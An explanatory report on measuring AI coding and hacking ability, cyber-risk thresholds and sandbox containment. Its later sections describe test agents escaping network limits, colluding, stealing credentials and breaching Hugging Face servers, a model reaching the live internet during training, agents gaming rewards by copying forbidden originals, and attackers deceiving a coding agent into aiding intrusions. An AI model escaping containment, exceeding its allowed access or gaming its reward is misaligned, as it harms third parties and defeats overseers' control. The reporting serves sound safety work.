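The task lengths and success rates are estimates, and the staff chose which tasks to give the agents. As people come to trust agents, they probably give them harder work, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was. An agent's success may also depend on human help. In OpenAI's previous report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

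### Do scores promise too much or too little?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records like these to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that agents at Google do so on tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give tasks more than 30 times as long.

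Naam's 16 minutes is compatible with OpenAI's 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours. A curve of METR's type with a slope of about 0.64 and a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes passes through both figures, though only roughly, because Naam adjusted his upward to allow for vague or impossible requests. Much of the contrast between them comes from requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50.

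That still leaves a large gap, since METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, a much older model, was 12 hours. Familiarity with the code may explain much of the gap. Naam notes that a specialist may need only a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and OpenAI's task lengths presumably reflect how long people who know its systems take. The rest of the gap is consistent with the merging study and Real-SWE, in which agents did worse when they needed a maintainer's approval or were asked to solve a business problem.

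Benchmarks may instead understate what agents can do, because they allow too little time, money and help. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. By comparison, an attempt in SnowPR by the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 cost 24 cents. At work, an agent can also ask a question, respond to a review or start again. The maintainers in METR's study might have accepted many of the rejected changes after one round of comments.

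A bigger budget doesn't always help much, though. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, in a public contest that people had already worked on for nearly two years. METR estimated that people had spent about $2,500 for each 1 percent of improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. Above a budget of about $3,300, human work was better value than even the most cost-effective model. Newer models may do better, and the estimate of human costs is rough.

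Whether a model's scores are more likely to overstate or understate its usefulness depends on how the buyer works. A team that sends an agent a vague request and expects finished code from one attempt will probably be disappointed, even by a model with excellent scores. But if a team has tests that can pick out a good attempt from several, it may get more from the model than the pass@1 score suggests.

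### A small private trial

A team can use about 40 tasks to find out how well a model handles the team's own work. If the team has several agents to choose from, it can first screen them on changes it has already merged, much as Snowflake did. These tasks need the same checks on their tests and project history as benchmark tasks do.

The main trial should use upcoming work:

1. Decide in advance what result would justify buying the agent, such as a 20 percent saving in staff time with no increase in bugs.
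2. Take the next 40 tasks in the queue, including the dull and badly described ones. Don't let anyone pick tasks that seem suitable for AI.
3. Have an engineer estimate how long each task would take by hand. Only then toss a coin to decide whether an agent or a person does it, and keep the task in that group whatever happens.
4. Run the agent with the harness, effort level and spending limit that staff would really use. Allow one round of review comments, as a human colleague would get.
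5. Remove names and other signs of authorship from all the changes, and give them to reviewers who didn't work on them. The reviewers accept or reject each change, give a reason, and record their time. Have a second person review a quarter of the changes to see how often reviewers disagree.
6. Count all the human time until the code is ready to merge. If someone gives up on the agent's work and starts again, count both efforts.
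7. Check a month later for bugs and for changes that the team had to undo.

The blind review gives the agent a fair human baseline, which METR had to construct from old patches. The count of human time matters most for the purchase. Here are invented results for 20 tasks in each group:

| Human hours | Agent group | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions or code | 5 | 50 |
| Reviewing | 8 | 6 |
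| Repairing after review | 10 | 4 |
| Redoing abandoned work | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 60 |

In the full count, the agent saved 42 percent of the time. Counting only the first row would make the team seem ten times as fast with the agent. If the tasks had taken a third as long by hand, and reviewing and repairing had taken the same time as before, both groups would have needed about 27 hours and the agent would have saved no time.

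With 20 tasks in each group, one unusually long task can change the result, so the team should also compare each task's actual time with its estimate and repeat the calculation without the longest task. A trial of this size can reveal a large saving or a clear failure, but it is too small to distinguish between two agents whose acceptance rates differ by five percentage points. The team would do better to choose between such agents by comparing their costs.

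## How hacking skill is measured and why it rises with coding skill

A model that does well in such a trial will probably also be good at finding security flaws. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make software do things its owner did not mean to allow, and an *exploit* is a working way to use one. Finding vulnerabilities mostly involves reading code and testing guesses about it, which programmers also do to fix bugs.

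### From a bug fix to a vulnerability

The agent that fixed the web shop's login read unfamiliar code, guessed that the capital letter caused the failure and wrote a test to check. A security reviewer would work the same way but might guess instead that the lower-case fix lets one customer into another's account. On a test copy of the shop, the reviewer would create two customers whose addresses differ only in capitals and check whether one can open the other's orders, which would mean the careless fix had created a vulnerability.

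Anthropic used much the same loop as in Codex to search for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (2026), the company put the model in an isolated container with a program's code, asked it to find a security flaw and let it work alone. The model read the code, formed hypotheses, ran the program to test them, and wrote a report with a demonstration of the flaw.

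Starting is harder for a security reviewer than for a developer fixing a bug. The developer knows that something is wrong and often roughly where, while the reviewer may read thousands of lines that contain no vulnerabilities.

Exploits are harder still. In the web shop, exploiting the flaw takes no extra work because the second customer only has to log in. But a modern browser has several layers of protection, so most flaws cause nothing worse than a crash. Getting from a crash to control of the machine can take several flaws and a lot of purpose-built code. That is closer to a long programming project than to a SWE-bench task, which may be why the ability to write such exploits appeared only once agents could work for hours.

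A computer can check an exploit as easily as a bug fix, for instance by testing whether the model retrieved a secret that only a successful exploit can reach. Developers could therefore train hacking skill directly by trial and error. Anthropic says it didn't directly train this skill in Mythos Preview, and that the model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. It gives a similar explanation for the more modest hacking skill of Claude Sonnet 5. Outsiders can't check either statement without the training data. Public code also includes many security fixes, so a model can learn a lot about vulnerabilities without special training.

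### Coding and hacking scores side by side

If the two skills share so much, their scores should rise together. OpenAI's models, in the first two rows below, fit this pattern well, but Anthropic's, in the other two, fit it less consistently. The first row uses figures from The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, and the second combines figures from OpenAI's launch page and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

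| Models | Coding | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 37.3, then 57.9 | ExploitBench: 78.5, then 100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | FrontierCode 2.0: half a point apart | Exploits for recent browser flaws: 50.5 and 53.5 |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5 | Close on many tests | Close at finding flaws, far apart at exploiting them |
| Opus 5.5 and Fable/Mythos 5.2 | FrontierCode 2.0: 45.5 and 49.1 | Rediscovering flaws: 81.3 and 89.6; roughly level elsewhere |

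The first row is weaker evidence of a link between coding and hacking skill than it seems, because a new flagship model usually improves at nearly everything, including spreadsheet work. Comparing two models that are close on one of these skills and far apart on the other is more informative.

Anthropic's *system card* for Opus 5, the document reporting the model's test results, risks and safeguards, describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. But SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Opus 5 was nearly as good at spotting vulnerabilities and well behind at turning them into exploits. Thezvi attributes the gap in exploitation partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. Opus 5 sells for half the price of Fable 5 and may be a smaller model, so training choices may not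 explain the whole gap. Still, it seems that skill at finding flaws comes with coding skill, while a developer has some control over how well a model exploits them.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are nearly level at most kinds of coding. Fable's lead on FrontierCode was small enough to be chance, and it trailed Opus 5.5 on ProgramBench. If hacking skill rises with coding skill, the two should be nearly level at hacking too. The hacking tests use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Mediasat reports a footnote in which Anthropic calls the new model's hacking ability roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on all its evaluations except the rediscovery of known flaws. This result would count against the link between coding and hacking skill only if Fable's coding lead were large, as it is on the very long tasks in FrontierSWE.

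A model that is good at attacking software isn't necessarily good at repairing it. Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that each involved fixing a real vulnerability. The model produced working code in 59.8 percent of them but closed the security hole in only 19.0 percent. It also ran out of time and cheated more than any earlier model on the test's leaderboard. Its safeguards may have passed some of the work to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's own skill could be higher than 19 percent, though an employer using it would still get the lower success rate.

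### Set puzzles and known flaws

In the simplest tests, called *capture the flag*, evaluators hide a short piece of text in a system with a weakness, and the model must find and exploit that weakness to read the text. ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create 'High' Cyber Threats* reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on such puzzles in August 2025 and the coding specialist GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own puzzles. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

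Each puzzle tests a particular skill, and the setup makes clear that there is something to find. A high score doesn't show that the model could find a weakness in a large program where none is known, or combine dozens of steps into an attack. The strongest models also solve nearly all the puzzles in some older sets, so those sets no longer show which of these models is better.

Rediscovery tests use flaws that people have already found in real software and published, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's test has 1,829 of them. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3 percent. Anthropic describes this as a 10.2 percent improvement, which is the relative gain. The same results also show a gain of 8.3 percentage points and a 44 percent drop in missed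 flaws, from about 342 to about 190. All three figures are correct, so a reader comparing two launch pages has to check which kind each one gives.

Because the right answers are known in advance, these tests are easy to score at scale. But a flaw with a catalogue entry and a published fix may well be in the training data, as with SWE-bench, so a model could recognise it instead of finding it. A separate score on flaws published after training ended would help. The share of known flaws found also leaves out false alarms, so a model that uselessly flagged every function in a program would score 100 percent.

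New flaws are better evidence because nobody has written about them yet. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, although each round of fixes had left fewer and subtler bugs. These reports favour Mythos more than Anthropic's footnote does. But Anthropic chose which users to quote, and a comparison between two scanning campaigns depends on how much each cost.

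### Building exploits

Exploit tests start with a known vulnerability and measure how much a model can do with it. Tech Times' *Anthropic's Most Dangerous Model Was Accessed Without Authorization on Day One* (2026) describes ExploitBench, which has 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model can earn up to 16 marks on each flaw. The first marks are for reaching the faulty code, and the last is for running arbitrary code, which normally means control of the program. Software checks each mark, so no judge has to decide whether an exploit would have worked.

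Partial marks make a large difference here, because few of the many models that can crash a browser can also take control of it. Working alone, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 marks and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30. With occasional guidance from a researcher, Mythos Preview took full control on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 did so on two. Each Mythos Preview run cost about twelve times as much as a GPT-5.5 run, a difference that matters less to a government than to a small-time criminal.

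Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra's knowledge ends on 30 April, so it can't have learned about these flaws in training. Infobae reports that Astra achieved full control in 31.5 percent of attempts on flaws from those months.

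Memory may explain some, but probably not all, of the drop from 100 to 31.5 percent. ExploitBench's designers chose flaws that they knew or strongly suspected would allow full control, and some of the newer flaws may not allow it. During the test, Astra also found and used two *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about, so it can't have memorised them.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached 53.5 percent on the recent flaws, apparently a big gain in ten weeks. The comparison depends on when the new model's training data ends, because the flaws date from the summer and a model released in November may have been trained on them. If the set still contains only 20 flaws, the three-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol is far too small to rank them.

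ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs, and with standard protections switched off. Its designers estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can be used to gain full control. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869, or 39 percent, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If the designers' estimate also holds for those 869, the model solved roughly 60 percent of the flaws that allow full control.

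### Simulated networks

An attack on a company involves many computers, and each step depends on the ones before it. AISI therefore builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with a goal for the agent to reach. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family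 of models.

These ranges had planted weaknesses, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with the protections a careful organisation would have and no way in left on purpose. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that reviewers from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found no complete route to the goal. AISI didn't expect any public model to complete the range in 2026.

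On 1 December, AISI announced that two AI models had solved its hardened cyber range. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
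| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model never fails. A model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would get 12 in a row in about one of every 20 sets of 12 attempts. But even 78 percent would be a high success rate on a network that expert reviewers thought they had closed.

A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems directly, so they started further inside the network than AISI had planned, though without any passwords. The result is poor evidence of a model's ability to break into a network from outside, but much better evidence of what it can do once inside, because the rest of the defences were still in place. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.

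The lack of human defenders probably matters most. A real security team might notice an intruder who spends 15 hours experimenting, though many organisations have nobody watching at night. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said such attacks would be detectable, but he also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations by themselves.

### Mythos Preview and the dispute over its abilities

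Anthropic claimed when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April that the model could find zero-days and build working exploits for them in every major operating system and web browser. Help Net Security reports that the model also found weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries, which programs use to encrypt web traffic and remote logins. In one test on flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview reported and agreed with its severity rating on 89 percent.

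Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it only to find and fix flaws, and Anthropic committed to providing $100 million of free use, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*.

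The restriction kept most outsiders from checking the claims. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who accepted some of the results but complained that the conditions and the human role were unclear. A company also gains publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell. Mythos Preview wasn't Anthropic's first model to find serious flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found more than 500 in open-source software by February.

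In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on finding vulnerabilities separately from the evidence on exploiting them. For exploiting, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models level. Epoch AI attributed this partly to testers using an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

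The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations disclosed far more serious vulnerabilities after April than before. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) puts their June total at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the earlier monthly record. But these organisations had also begun to spend far more on searching. Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system by running Mythos Preview about 1,000 times, for under $20,000 in total. If each run has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, 1,000 runs have a 63 percent chance of finding it.

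A model with a third of that chance per run does equally well with 3,000 runs. A weaker model given more runs could therefore have produced much of the spike, as long as the flaw wasn't entirely beyond its ability.

The startup AISLE supported this explanation by reporting that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is fairly weak evidence, because recognising a published flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase. The results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, are stronger evidence. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than the earlier tools.

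Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Fewer false alarms can save a lot of work. If checking a report takes two hours and one report in ten is real, an expert spends 20 hours for each real flaw. If half are real, that drops to four hours. The model's skill with exploits also helps, since a working exploit shows that the flaw is real.

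Later results support this mixed assessment. On the November rediscovery test, the restricted model was only modestly better than the publicly available Opus 5.5. The main advance was in exploiting flaws, and within five months OpenAI had a public model that got a perfect score on the benchmark where Mythos Preview had stood out. Anthropic was right about the direction of change, but its announcement made the gain in finding flaws sound larger than the evidence showed.

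### From scores to thresholds

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a policy with set levels of risk, to decide what safeguards a model needs. In cybersecurity, the two upper levels are High and Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, the month it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models High rather than Critical because they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out an attack from start to finish on their own.

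A model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

GPT-6 Astra became the first model at this level in September. OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on sessions in which experts set the model to work on a hardened browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working exploits. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. In November, it rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Within eleven weeks, the rating had extended from the flagship to the cheap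 model that OpenAI recommends for everyday work.

A model can be rated Critical without being able to break into everything. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models' hacking skills. The success rate rose from 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30 percent for GPT-6 Astra on medium challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top group, called Elite. GPT-6.2 Astra also solved none of the 15 hardest challenges. Deciding that such results amount to success in "many" protected systems takes judgment because OpenAI's framework sets no number.

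Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached its second tier, which requires a model to conduct operations entirely by itself, develop new offensive methods and adapt to keep its access. That tier demands more than OpenAI's Critical level, so the different ratings don't show that Mythos 5.2 is less capable than GPT-6.2 Sol. Thezvi objects that Anthropic doesn't explain what result would have changed its mind, which is a fair complaint about both companies. A threshold is much more useful if a company commits to the tests and scores in advance, because companies face commercial pressure to find that a finished model falls just short.

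### One model in two versions

Since June, Anthropic has sold the same underlying model under two names. Mythos goes to organisations it has vetted, while Fable is available to everyone and comes with *classifiers*, separate programs that check requests and block risky ones. In Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the difference was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow". A low hacking score for Fable therefore measures its safeguards. Mythos's scores are the relevant ones for assessing the danger if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model.

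The link between coding and hacking makes it hard for classifiers to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. A developer who asks why a program crashes on a certain input may want to fix the crash or exploit it, and the request looks the same either way. Anthropic admitted that a new classifier for Fable 5 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It reports about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and claims equally strong protection. OpenAI accepted a similar tradeoff when it tightened the restrictions on GPT-6.2, which is now less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for cybersecurity work that OpenAI permits.

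Anthropic has tried to separate defenders from attackers by the kind of code they work on. It says that, starting with Opus 5, it lets all users search for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software. This distinction is sensible for a company's private software, because defenders normally have the source code and attackers often don't. It does little for open-source projects, because attackers can read their source code too.

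### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone then fixes them. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Some projects may have fixed flaws without telling anyone, and some reports were recent. Even so, maintainers, many of them volunteers, can't fix flaws as fast as the models find them. Compagna's results suggest that agents can't yet be relied on to make the repairs.

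Attackers need only one unpatched flaw. According to an industry comment in SecurityBrief, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, while Mythos Preview needed a day or less to build an exploit from a published flaw. Every published fix also reveals where the flaw was, so the danger can rise for anyone who is slow to install it.

Attackers have already misused ordinary AI coding tools. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in a spying operation. In August 2026, according to Mediasat, attackers got Cursor's agent to help them attack seven companies by telling it that the intrusion wasn't real. A restriction on Mythos alone would not have affected either case.

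Releasing the strongest models to defenders first still seems right, because it gives them time to find the worst flaws before attackers have the same tools. But the head start is short. Haigh expects openly downloadable models to match the current ones at hacking during 2027, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and to patch the rest within hours.

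## How to test a strong coding model inside a sandbox

If a model can find unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems, the tester has to assume it could find flaws in the sandbox too. The sandbox should let the model work normally while preventing its mistakes and any misbehaviour from affecting anything outside.

### What a sandbox has to do

Suppose a tester asks an agent to fix the web shop's login bug. The agent will install packages, start a copy of the shop and run commands that nobody has checked, and one of those commands might delete every file the agent can access. Testers usually protect against this by running each attempt in a fresh copy of the environment and deleting that copy afterwards.

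The sandbox also has to keep the agent from finding the answers. An agent may find them even without internet access and after the tester has removed the real fix and the project's later history. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent, given only a stored copy of the web for a search task, guessed which benchmark the task came from and found that benchmark's dataset in the stored copy.

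Other people's systems need protection as well. The shop's settings file may contain a real key for a payment service or the address of the live customer database. An agent that tests its login fix ten thousand times on the live site could do real harm without disobeying any instruction. In case something goes wrong, the tester needs a record of every command, its output and every attempted connection, stored where the agent can't change it.

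A perfectly isolated sandbox might be useless for testing. Before July 2026, OpenAI gave agents in its research sandboxes a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. It controlled network access separately, more strictly for some tasks than for others. This design was reasonable for realistic work, but a browser and a package installer both need a connection outside the sandbox.

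### Containers, virtual machines and disconnected hardware

A *container* gives a program its own files and its own view of the computer, but all the containers on a computer share the core of its operating system. Containers start in about a second and use few resources, so they suit benchmarks with thousands of attempts. But one flaw in the shared core can expose the whole computer.

A *virtual machine* is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system. An agent that took over that operating system would still have to get through the program that runs the virtual machine. Virtual machines need more memory and start more slowly, though lightweight versions called *micro virtual machines* reduce the difference. After the July incident, OpenAI required them for all work in the research system involved.

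Disconnected hardware means separate computers with no link to any other network. An agent that exploits a software flaw on such a computer still cannot reach the internet. The remaining risk comes from people, who have to carry files in and out.

| Type | What separates the agent from other systems | Main weakness | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Limits set by an operating system it shares with the host | A flaw in the shared core | Ordinary coding tests of weaker models |
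| Virtual machine | Its own operating system and the program that runs the imitation computer | A flaw in that program | Most tests of strong models |
| Disconnected hardware | No link to other networks | People and the files they carry | Hacking tests of unreleased models |

Only someone who has a copy of the model can test it entirely on disconnected hardware, and an outside tester usually reaches the model over the internet. The tester can still run the model's code on a computer with no internet connection. The harness, which connects to the model's maker, stays outside the sandbox and passes in only the commands that the model requests.

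Isolating the agent from the host computer and isolating it from the network are separate tasks. A virtual machine with open internet access protects the tester's computer but leaves other computers exposed to the agent.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. It switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, pooled what they learned and searched other companies' systems for ExploitGym's answers.

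Hugging Face suffered the most. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers, took credentials, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on the site. The agents also used four accounts on four other services and took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

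Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI, which was running the test, did not get an alert from its own monitoring until 19 July, and it connected the alert to the intrusion the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The people in charge of responding to the outage did not understand how much the agents had been communicating.

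OpenAI then stopped using ExploitGym, locked away the research model that had done most of the damage, and removed the shared package service from its research sandboxes. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their work mostly covered one week in July, so it independently checks part of OpenAI's account. A wider review found more cases. By late October, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

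### The pause in September

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during a training run and sent questions to a public chatbot. This failure was much smaller than the one in July. But in its *safety case*, the written argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

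OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October with stronger containment. It gave up training that particular model. Since then it has trained its frontier models without live internet access, using stored web pages in what it calls an offline world.

OpenAI also gave teams of its strongest hacking models access to the code and settings in isolated copies of its infrastructure and had them look for ways out. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this search as part of the new approach, and OpenAI has reserved computing power to continue it.

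### Does more skill mean more risk?

Coding skill arguably makes a model riskier to test. A sandbox is software, so it has flaws, and a more able agent is more likely to find them. The scoring may also reward the agent for using them. Hacking tests even require the same skills that an escape would.

Flaws in sandboxes seem to be common, but complete escapes that nobody notices seem much rarer. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few connected services for logging and similar jobs, and that its test agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. The agents also found ways out of virtual machines. However, they had more information than a model under test should have, and they found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing.

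The evidence that more capable agents find more flaws is good but harder to interpret. In July, the research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI describes it as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did less. But the research model had also trained during weeks when agents had unintended internet access, so it may have learned habits that Sol lacked. Agents also became more likely to probe the sandbox the longer they worked. The steep rise in scores on exploit-building tests is better evidence that capability matters than the July incident is.

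OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded exploitation. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. Such behaviour became more common over the training run. In September, however, the model did something that the scoring already penalised.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from being able to escape to trying to, because a capable model may never try. In Gray Swan's tests, some of the models best at hacking were among those that cheated least. The setup also matters. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions.

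Cutting the chance of escape a hundredfold may still not be enough in a large test. Running ExploitGym's 898 tasks five times each takes 4,490 runs. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of escaping in each run, at least one escape is practically certain. If the chance per run is 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one escape is still about 36 percent ($1 - 0.9999^{4490} \approx 0.36$). These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they weren't in July, when agents passed on their discoveries.

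Hacking tests require the skills a model would use to escape, since writing an exploit for a browser is much like writing one for a sandbox. Ordinary tasks are risky too. The September model was doing a search task, and one of the first incidents in May began with a spreadsheet that linked to files the agent couldn't open.

The argument supports stronger containment, but no one can use it to predict how likely a given model is to escape. Skill also affects how much harm an escape does. A weak agent that reached the internet in July would probably not have got far inside Hugging Face.

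### Preparing the test

**The first step is to estimate the model's ability.** Before running the full set of tasks, the tester can start with the scores of the model's predecessor, assume that the new model is better, and run a few short tasks at low effort. For a released model, the tester can also use the maker's own risk rating. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company applied this rule to Astra. On 7 August, weeks before launch, OpenAI decided that the model might be at that level and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools.

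**Isolation should match the model's estimated ability.** An older model that fixes small bugs can work in a container with no network access. Each attempt by a current flagship model should run in its own virtual machine, on computers that hold nothing else of value, with a separate system blocking its network traffic. A team running a hacking test on an unreleased model should consider using computers with no network connection.

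In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed three layers of containment for its research: sandboxes that limit what a model may do, virtual machines around them, and network barriers that cut the cluster off from the internet. The cluster isn't fully disconnected, because running and monitoring the experiments requires some links. If each layer fails once in 100 attempts, independently of the others, all three fail together once in a million attempts. The real figure may be close to one in 100 if the same administrator password opens all three.

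**The sandbox should have no real credentials or live connections.** The tester should search the task files for passwords and keys, replace them with fakes, and give each attempt its own login, valid only for that attempt. OpenAI stopped giving its research workloads a shared login in July. Where possible, the tester should copy packages and web pages into the sandbox beforehand, so that no agent needs a service that can itself reach the internet.

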